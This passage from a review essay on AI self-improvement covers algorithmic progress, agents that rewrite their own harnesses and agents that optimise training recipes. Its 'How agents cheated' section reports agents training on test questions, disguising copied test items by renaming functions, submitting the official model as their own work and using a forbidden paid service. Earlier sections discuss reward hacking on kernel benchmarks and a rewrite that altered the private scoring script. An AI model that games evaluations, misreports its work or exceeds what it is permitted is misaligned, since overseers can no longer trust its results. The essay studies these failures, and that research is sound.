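For more recent models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. Models often reach nearly full marks on a benchmark within a year or two, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model of capability A scores

σ(α(A − D))

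on a benchmark of difficulty D. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together put every model on one scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

To separate compute from everything else, Ho and colleagues wrote capability as

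A = k ln F + q,

where F is the training compute and q is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ in compute. The average value was 0.168. Among the best models, q rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Better algorithms and data thus supplied slightly more than half of the yearly gain. The remaining 0.25 units imply that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fourfold growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

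The division is much less certain than this arithmetic suggests. The compute needed for a given capability fell fourfold a year based on one Llama family and twentyfold based on another, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The equation also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which the MIT experiments contradict. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some published estimates describe the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one, so their agreement may be a coincidence.

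q also measures more than algorithms. Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The two architectures are too similar to explain such a difference, and Epoch AI thinks that better data, including text written by stronger models, explains much of it.

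Figures from Anthropic also suggest that raw compute is not the main cause of recent gains. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that total includes post-training. Since the figure covers most of the models but not all, the largest may have used more.

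Kaplan also compared models with similar pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons show that post-training can add a great deal to a model whose pretraining has not improved, but not how much of the gain came from better algorithms, because developers also use compute for post-training and the scores came from different test set-ups.

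Reasoning models such as o3 are hard to classify as either inventions or refinements. Ho and colleagues call them a paradigm shift, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) credits them with an acceleration that appears in three of its four measures of capability. But they are still transformers that developers first train to predict the next token. So either new paradigms can arrive only a few years apart, or refinement can speed up progress substantially.

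### What the sceptics think is missing

Some prominent researchers think language models lack something that further refinement will not supply. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations of the world. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". They also think ideas they have already developed can cure catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

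This is a serious objection to the claim that today's models learn as people do, but it's less clearly an obstacle to designing successors. Training a new model every few months is also a way to learn, since each new set of weights draws on what earlier models and experiments have revealed, though it is slower and more expensive than learning on the job.

According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects that the first AI with general human abilities may use deep learning but will not be a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else.

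Others doubt what recent gains show. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who later co-wrote the study of pretraining data, observed that companies were teaching models skills such as web browsing and spreadsheet work in purpose-built practice environments. He argued that this approach is "doomed" if a human-like learner is close. By November 2026 he had changed his mind, and he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

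Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that progress on such tasks doesn't imply progress in the other abilities that self-improvement needs. He cites an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from papers submitted to a 2026 conference, without seeing the papers, and their human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) accepts that AI has solved hard open problems but concludes that its ability to produce paradigm shifts "remains unproven".

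The experiment is the strongest evidence here because it tested the judgement an LLM agent would need to design its successor. Sutton, LeCun and Marcus make predictions about general intelligence, but a system could be a very good AI researcher without full general intelligence.

### Two replies

AI progress may not depend much on the abilities that agents still lack, such as good research taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, building infrastructure and supervising training runs. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Anthropic expects acceleration to compound even without good research taste, which is reasonable if most progress is incremental work that agents can already do.

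The record gives this reply considerable support. Many improvements in pretraining data came from the simple procedure of filtering the text differently, training a small model on it and checking whether the scores rose. Patel and Han credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could test such changes in the same way. Similarly, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much.

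Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that advanced AI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this makes it remote. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for an event grows with the time since the last one. In its usual form, if T years have passed since the last such invention, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T/(T + t). Nine years after the transformer, this gives a 50% chance of a comparable invention within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an invention as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, those waits are 16 years and about five.

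These figures depend heavily on which inventions count. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes training models to reason step by step, which he dates to 2024. Measuring from that date would give a 25% chance of a comparable advance within eight months. A rule based on a single interval also doesn't account for whether the next idea is harder to find. Alexander answers that the number of researchers has grown very fast and will grow faster once AI contributes.

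His other argument, which does not depend on the rule, is that companies have little reason to bet on a new paradigm while adding compute to the current one still produces better models. If that stopped working, they would try the alternatives they already had, and could immediately give a promising one the amount of compute that the transformer took years to get. This is plausible, but it assumes that one of those alternatives would work. It also leaves open whether people or agents would find it. If people did, AI progress would continue, but agents would not have designed their own successors unaided.

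### One better successor and a long series

Every major language model since GPT-2 has improved on earlier models while remaining a transformer. An agent that made only this kind of progress would still design a better successor, so it may not need to invent a new paradigm.

An indefinite series of successors is a harder test, because rapidly growing compute helped past refinement. When Patel and Han combined the 2025 model recipe with the 2025 data, training needed 1.57 times less compute for each year since 2019, or about 15 times less over six years. Compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, so it rises by as much in only two years. These small experiments left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data. But many of the data gains came from choosing better subsets of the same web pages, and developers cannot keep doing that indefinitely.

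The same problem affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Some of them use r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress speeds up with each round of improvement if r is above one and slows if it is below one. Researchers who measure the value of an invention such as the transformer after compute has grown will overestimate r for a loop that improves only software, because compute in that loop would stay roughly constant.

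In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this correction is small because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The later algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient, but only 2.5 times when the company tests them with the 2025 compute budget. This lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Even that difference could matter, because Epoch AI notes that published estimates of r lie on both sides of one.

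An agent looking for a new paradigm would also have to recognise it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a valuable invention may bring little benefit in small models, or even make them worse. An agent that tested each idea once at small scale, and kept only those that lowered the loss, would discard such an invention. It could instead train models of several sizes and compare how fast the loss falls with scale, but that takes more compute for every idea, and the trend may still change at larger scales. An agent with little compute might therefore never learn that one of its ideas was valuable.

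## A research agent that rewrites its own software

An agent needs much less compute to test a change to its own harness than to test a new learning paradigm, because it can keep using the same language model. Much of the experimental work on self-improvement therefore focuses on the harness, and the successors it produces are changed agents rather than new models.

### From proof to testing

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code and goal. It searches for proofs and changes its code only when it has proved that the change is useful and that continuing to search for a different one would not be better. The second condition means the program cannot get stuck with a local improvement.

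Such proofs are impractical for an agent built on a language model. Whether a new search tool helps, for example, depends on how the model's training prepared it to use such tools. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) replaced proof with testing. The system began with one coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from a growing archive read the logs of its own test results, chose a feature to add and edited its own code. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and archived it if it could still edit code. High-scoring agents with few offspring were most likely to be chosen as parents, but every archived agent had some chance, so a weak version could still lead to a strong one.

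The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* collects published comparisons in which the SWE-bench score reached only 23% without the archive, and 39% when the original agent made all the changes. So 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench did not require an agent that was better at making changes.

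The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. That assumption is reasonable for a coding agent, because editing its own code is a programming task. It is less obviously true of a research agent, which also has to decide what is worth trying.

### Two loops and two scores

In September 2026, the company Weco AI applied the idea to one of the research agents it develops. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting system, AIDE², which has two loops.

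In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a measurable goal, such as making a small model more accurate. It writes a new version, runs it, reads the score and decides which version to edit next. When it has spent a fixed dollar budget on model calls and running its code, it submits one version. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, algorithms for optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and harnesses for other agents.

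The agent sees only a public score while it works. The system then scores the submitted version on private data and averages the results into a grade:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ_t r_t(x_t).

Here a is the agent, T is the number of tasks, x_t is the version that the agent submits for task t, and r_t is the private score. A version that overfits to the public data and scores 0.90 on them but 0.65 on the private data contributes only 0.65 to the sum. The system runs each task several times because the results vary.

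The outer loop treats the research agent as the code to improve. A second agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The new agent replaces it only if g rises. Every research agent gets the same budget for a given task, so a rewrite cannot raise g by using a larger budget, but it can fit in more attempts by wasting less.

The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of an earlier Weco agent and ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model. Weco's production research agent, which people had developed over two years, did the rewriting and ran on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents being revised did none of the rewriting in the main run. Liu and colleagues call a process recursive only if the improver also improves, so by their definition this was repeated optimisation and not yet recursive. Srikanth and colleagues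 use "recursive" more broadly, for any loop in which each accepted rewrite of a research agent becomes the code that the next round edits.

### Eight days of rewriting

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites, of which the system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. In two further complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a system that selected on that score could have accepted them.

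The final grade probably overstates the gain. The research agents never saw the private scores, but the system compared dozens of grades and kept the highest, which favours lucky results. If 100 equally good agents received grades with a standard error of 0.01 (an illustrative figure), the highest would on average be about 0.025 too high. The total rise of 0.075 is larger than that, but the seven accepted rewrites added an average of only 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so some of the seven may not have been real improvements. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) also cites evidence that this kind of search overfits when researchers report results on the benchmark that guided it.

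The last accepted agent, AIDE₈₅, chooses among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, whereas AIDE₀ always edited its highest-scoring solution. AIDE₈₅'s rule for choosing balances past success against trying neglected options. Every five steps, it also continues the best solution under a different strategy, so that it can escape a dead end without discarding good work. Its prompts include a short summary of its history rather than the whole history, plus recent error messages when many of its attempts fail. On two outside benchmarks, its prompts were about 50 times shorter by the end of a run.

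These are useful engineering changes, but most of them closely resemble published work. The rule for choosing strategies dates from 2002. The rejected proposals included versions of standard techniques such as genetic algorithms, restart policies and majority voting. Srikanth and colleagues found no direct precedent for one representative rejected idea, suspecting overfitting when the search kept returning to the same solution. It scored 0.004 below the best agent at the time, too small a difference to show whether the idea was any good. This record fits the first claim of the new-theory argument, that agents optimise within frameworks people gave them.

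AIDE₈₅ also includes a patch, added in one rewrite, that repaired a test. The private scoring script for one task had failed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it could have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. It also means that the agent's code could affect how the private scoring ran, so the evaluator was not fully separate from the agent.

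### Results on outside tasks

Srikanth and colleagues ran a better test by checking whether the gains carried over to four benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains tasks from research code. Their WeatherBench 2 task was to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting program, which was unlike any of the original tasks. AIDE₄₇ is the agent accepted at step 47 of the main run. Higher scores are better, and the ranges are one standard error.

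| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both rewritten agents clearly beat AIDE₀ on every benchmark, so the loop did produce better research agents. AIDE₈₅ also clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, roughly tied with it on FML-Bench and had a small, uncertain lead on MLE-Bench. On the weather task, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found the same family of numerical changes in every run, while the human-built agent found a comparable solution at most once. This result is striking, but it rests on one task and three runs per agent. The two rewrites after step 47 clearly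 improved results only on ALE-Bench.

The rewritten agents also did less reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and showed them only each kernel's speed in isolation. They then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel looked more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that speedup in the training program. The rate was 55% for AIDE₀, 39% for AIDE₄₇, 32% for AIDE₈₅ and 39% for the human-built agent.

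The loop did not select for this directly, but it used private scores, which favoured solutions that held up on new data. There were only 38 pairs of kernels and training programs, so AIDE₈₅'s advantage over the human-built agent amounts to three pairs. The measure also can't distinguish exploiting the speed test from honestly writing a kernel that worked badly elsewhere. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is that AIDE₈₅ reminds the model, in every request for code, that private data will decide the score.

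### How far such gains generalise

AIDE² selected its agents on a varied set of tasks. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) examined what happens when agents improve on a narrower set. It tested three methods other than AIDE²: ACE, which revises a written playbook; AHE, which revises an agent's prompts, tools and code; and Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the part of the system that proposes changes. The tasks were six games that exercise exploration, reasoning or planning. Each method refined an agent on one game at a time, which gave 18 combinations.

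| What the refined agent then attempted | Cases in which it beat the earlier agent |
|---|---|
| The same tasks again | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that mainly needs the same ability | 9 of 18 |
| A game that mainly needs a different ability (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

The gains usually extended to new tasks in the same game, so simple memorisation cannot fully explain them. They extended to other games about half the time. AHE, for instance, closed 99% of the gap to a reference score on new tasks in Combat, and 88% on harder ones, but the agent it refined on Combat did slightly worse at Farm than an unrefined agent. Hyperagents, surprisingly, did better at Farm after refinement on Combat than after refinement on Farm itself.

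Variety in the training tasks may explain part of the difference from AIDE². In Xu and colleagues' tests, Hyperagents scored 0.772 on new tasks after practising on a single instance of Combat, and 1.433 after practising on random instances of the same difficulty. On the game Hero, however, the single instance gave a slightly better result on new tasks of the same difficulty.

Other experiments have produced mixed evidence on how useful it is to rewrite a harness, given that an agent could use the same resources to make more attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches with equal resources. According to *Dalek* (2026), which summarises that comparison, rewriting did not consistently win, and its gains carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live* (2026), an evolved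 harness solved 65.7% of tasks and the original 64.2%, a statistical tie. The method in *HarnessBank* (2026) did better, raising the success rate on unseen command-line tasks from 36.1% to 45.4% and producing significant gains on five other benchmarks. Harness rewriting can therefore produce lasting improvements, but not reliably enough to assume them without a held-out test.

### Whether a better researcher is a better improver

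For the gains to compound, the rewritten agents must also become better at rewriting agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call the ignition test. They put AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop for three runs and the human-built agent in charge for another three. All six runs lasted 50 steps and began with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to rewrite. *Who Improves the Robot* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison, with the same starting system, experience and budget on each side.

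The runs under AIDE₄₇ ended with an average grade of 0.780, and those under the human-built agent with 0.782. The AIDE₄₇ runs neared their final level after about 20 steps and the others after about 40, which might mean that AIDE₄₇ made improvements faster. But results varied widely between runs, and Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive. A firmer answer would have required more runs and testing every final agent on outside benchmarks, which they judged too expensive.

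The test set a high bar because people had spent two years on the agent that AIDE₄₇ had to beat. Nobody tested AIDE₀ in the outer loop, so AIDE₄₇ may well be better than its ancestor at improving agents. Both averages were also close to the 0.778 that the main run had reached, so the tasks may have had little room to show a difference. Still, AIDE₄₇'s skill at research tasks, which had let it beat the human-built agent on three of the four outside benchmarks, gave it no clear advantage at rewriting agents.

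One reason may be that AIDE² never selected agents for their ability to design the next one. Its outer loop keeps the agent with the highest g. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which addresses this mismatch by judging an agent by how well its descendants perform.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an improver can get better at its job. The researchers let the system rewrite itself while it judged research papers and designed rewards for robots. Then they froze the resulting improver and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median score over five runs was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original improver. Moving only the evolved improver to the new task gave 0.620, while moving only the evolved task-solving agent gave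 0.100. During its earlier work, the improver had added a log of past results and a memory of what it had learned from them.

This is a real gain in the ability to improve, but the low starting score exaggerates it. The first agent scored zero because it did not format its answers correctly, so part of the evolved improver's success was fixing that. The advantage mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. Systems that began with the evolved improver reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant.

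Two other comparisons point to a modest benefit from changing the improver. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the original improver and a rewritten one each worked on the same system with the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one 7.2, although gains still levelled off over successive rounds. Xu and colleagues refined an existing coding agent on Combat with and without permission to change the improver. The agent started at 0.751 and reached 1.207 with a fixed improver and 1.326 with a changeable one, so the fixed improver achieved about four fifths of the larger gain. No experiment here shows a series of improvers that each bring larger gains than the last.

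Agents may also neglect the improver unless people direct them to it. Xu and colleagues examined 915 changes that the three methods had kept in the main experiment and found that 88% were to prompts and memory, 12% were to the rest of the harness, and none were to the improver, although Hyperagents had permission to change it. Changes to the improver became common only when the researchers explicitly set up self-modification of the improver, and they then made up between 20% and 45% of the total.

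### What stayed fixed

In AIDE², people chose the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting rewrites, and the outer loop could not change them. A fixed rule makes the experiment easier to interpret and control, but it limits what the loop can discover. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. An agent that could write harder tests might keep improving for longer, but it could also write tests that happened to favour it.

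The weights of the language models did not change either. A better harness can partly make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with AIDE₈₅, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with AIDE₀. AIDE₈₅'s shorter prompts helped, since 48 of AIDE₀'s runs at that budget ended early when their prompts exceeded the model's limit. But on MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ gave Claude Fable 5 no measurable gain, so some of what the loop discovered may matter less as models get stronger.

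A weak model can also make the loop fail altogether. *Dalek* describes STOP, an earlier system that repeatedly applied an improver to its own code. STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. A Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle get past this limit by rewriting the program that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later work because the training takes so much compute.

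## Agents that optimise a given training recipe

Besides its harness, an agent can change the code, settings and data that produce a model's weights. Agents have had their best results here when people have fixed the goal and how to measure it. The agent then only has to propose changes, run them and keep the ones that score well.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

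The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. A program that leaves its chip idle 98% of the time could become 50 times as fast without any new idea, but code that a company has tuned for years could not. The rise in speedup from 3 to 52 is more informative because the task stayed the same. The comparison with people is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how far a researcher would get in a week.

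AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that proposes programs and keeps the best, was an early industrial example. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini models. The kernel that does these multiplications became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. DeepMind also said such work now took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering.

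Amdahl's law explains why a 23% speedup saved so little. If one component takes up a fraction p of a program's running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With s = 1.23, a saving of 1% implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5%.

The same method works on ordinary production software. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to speed up its website and desktop app. The wait before a user could type on a fresh page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55 seconds. The engineers found that Claude could speed up anything it could measure, so they kept looking for more things to measure.

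### Autoresearch and the classical optimisers

Faster code produces the same model sooner. Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is meant to produce a better one. It gives an agent a single file of training code for a language model with about 50 million parameters. The agent edits the file, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, reads the score and edits again. It may change anything in the file, including the architecture and the update rule. The score is the model's loss on text outside its training data, in bits per byte:

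bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Lower is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the score comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

Ordinary optimisation software can attempt much of the same task. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's file, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, and set a range for each. They then compared agents with classical methods, including CMA-ES and TPE. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored well. TPE estimates where the good and bad settings from past trials lie, then tries new ones that look more like the good ones. The researchers also built a hybrid, Centaur, in which a language model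 receives CMA-ES's current state and can override its proposal on 30% of trials.

Every method had 24 hours of training time. The table gives the average best score over three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
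| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random choice | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Karpathy's starting settings | Nothing | about 0.991 |

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this comparison as evidence that the agent's edits "behave like hyperparameter search" and lose to CMA-ES and TPE. The agent did lose with the weaker Qwen model, but with Claude Opus 4.6 its average was better than CMA-ES's and 0.0002 worse than TPE's. That gap is far smaller than the variation between runs, so a draw is a fairer description.

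Even a draw is disappointing for the agent, which could rewrite the whole file while TPE could adjust only 14 numbers. Either most of its useful changes were no better than tuning, or deeper changes do not help in five-minute runs. The time limit also favoured the agents, because it did not count the time their language models took to respond.

The gains were modest for every method. A drop from 0.991 to 0.977 is a 1.4% reduction in loss. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, as in the published fits with no irreducible loss term, the same reduction would otherwise take about a third more compute.

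Some of the language models also learned little from their failures. Two methods that used Qwen3.5-27B to search the 14 hyperparameters ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, even though the model had access to every earlier trial. Random choice ran out of memory in 56% of trials, and TPE in only 11%. When agents edited the code directly, stronger models had this problem much less often, with Claude Opus 4.6 running out of memory in 5% of trials. Centaur's good result suggests that it helps to combine a language model's knowledge of transformers with a classical optimiser's record of past trials, though three runs are too few to be sure of Centaur's lead.

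### Post-training a small model from scratch

Post-training gives an agent much more to decide. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gives an agent a pretrained model, a target test and ten hours on one chip. The benchmark uses four models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. The agent gets internet access but no starting code or data. It may choose any data, training algorithm and settings, but it must not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a different model.

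In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the model Gemma-3-4B at writing short programs. It collected 203,178 training examples and filtered out any that resembled the test. Training timed out after almost six hours, with 38% of the work done. The agent trained on 20,000 examples instead, repaired a missing configuration file and used the remaining time for a larger run. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the agent's language-model calls cost $4.62.

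Rank and colleagues compare the results with the official versions of the same models, which the developers had post-trained themselves. The overall score is a weighted average in which test i has a weight proportional to

1 / (official score_i − untrained score_i).

Tests on which official post-training produced smaller gains count for more. The untrained models scored 7.5%, the best agent (using Claude Opus 4.6) 23.2%, and the official versions 51.1%.

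Much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. When Rank and colleagues showed the untrained models a few worked examples in the prompt, the models scored 18.1%. Agents beat the official versions in three cases. The largest margin was in function calling, where an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's version. However, Google had trained its version as a general-purpose assistant, while the agent had to improve only one skill.

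Agents have improved quickly since. In a later version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scores about 28%. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three of the four models. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. This closed 79% of the gap. The best agent in the original test closed 36%, though that figure is an average over all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one at function calling, by 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored 13.6% in creative writing, where the official version scored 49.2%.

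The agents in the original test were free to invent a training algorithm, but they all relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples of good answers. Only agents running Claude models added reinforcement learning, using a published method, and one of them once tried another published technique. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings, sometimes through ten versions of a training script. We would expect this if the new-theory argument is right, but a ten-hour limit also makes a reliable standard method the sensible choice.

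Other researchers have tried to make agents better at this task. Some have changed the harness, for example by having the agent explore different ways of building a dataset as branches of a tree. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training tasks for agents to practise on. Developers can then train a model's weights on records of the agents' attempts. If that works well, the new model would be better at training models, which is closer to recursive self-improvement than a better score on any one test.

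### How agents cheated

Agents can also exploit a fixed measure. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' code and data for cheating, and assigned the untrained model's score to any run it flagged. In one set of evaluations, it flagged 23 cases across five agents. Some agents trained directly on the test questions. MiniMax M2.5 repeated a full set of science questions ten times and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to detect. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model as its own work.

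In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used a paid OpenAI service to generate training data, although it was allowed to use the service only for evaluation. About two and a half hours into the run, it had noted that generating training data this way was forbidden, but it did so about four and a half hours later, after repeated failures. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text that the model could still see. The same agent also trained three of the four models on test data for function use, which makes its 89% score with Gemma-3-4B harder to trust, even though the researchers penalised the runs they caught.

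Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score and the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score and no flags, so capability doesn't seem to be the only cause. The language model that checked the runs could also miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules.

### Choosing only the data

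When an agent controls the whole training process, it is hard to tell whether a good result came from its data, its settings or its engineering. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixed most of it and let agents choose only the training examples and a limited set of training options. All the agents trained the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Each run had a limit of 16 hours and $500 of training.

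The baseline is the same model before the agent trained it. The table shows the highest and lowest final scores among four agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Test | Before training | Best agent | Worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 12% | 46% | 33% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 22% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder problems) | 0% | 9% | 1% |
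| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30% | 53% | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1% | 20% | 6% |

The model improved in 20 of the 24 combinations of agent and test, and got worse in the other four. Meng and colleagues report no cheating, and agents had fewer ways to cheat because they submitted data to a separate training and scoring service. But the final scores came from the same test questions the agents had used to choose between versions, so the scores may overstate how much the model would improve on new questions.

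Meng and colleagues also examined whether agents learned from feedback. In 14 of the 24 combinations (58%), a later attempt beat the first, which is no better than chance. If n attempts differ only by chance, the best one comes after the first with probability 1 − 1/n. The median run had four or five attempts, for which this probability is 75% or 80%.

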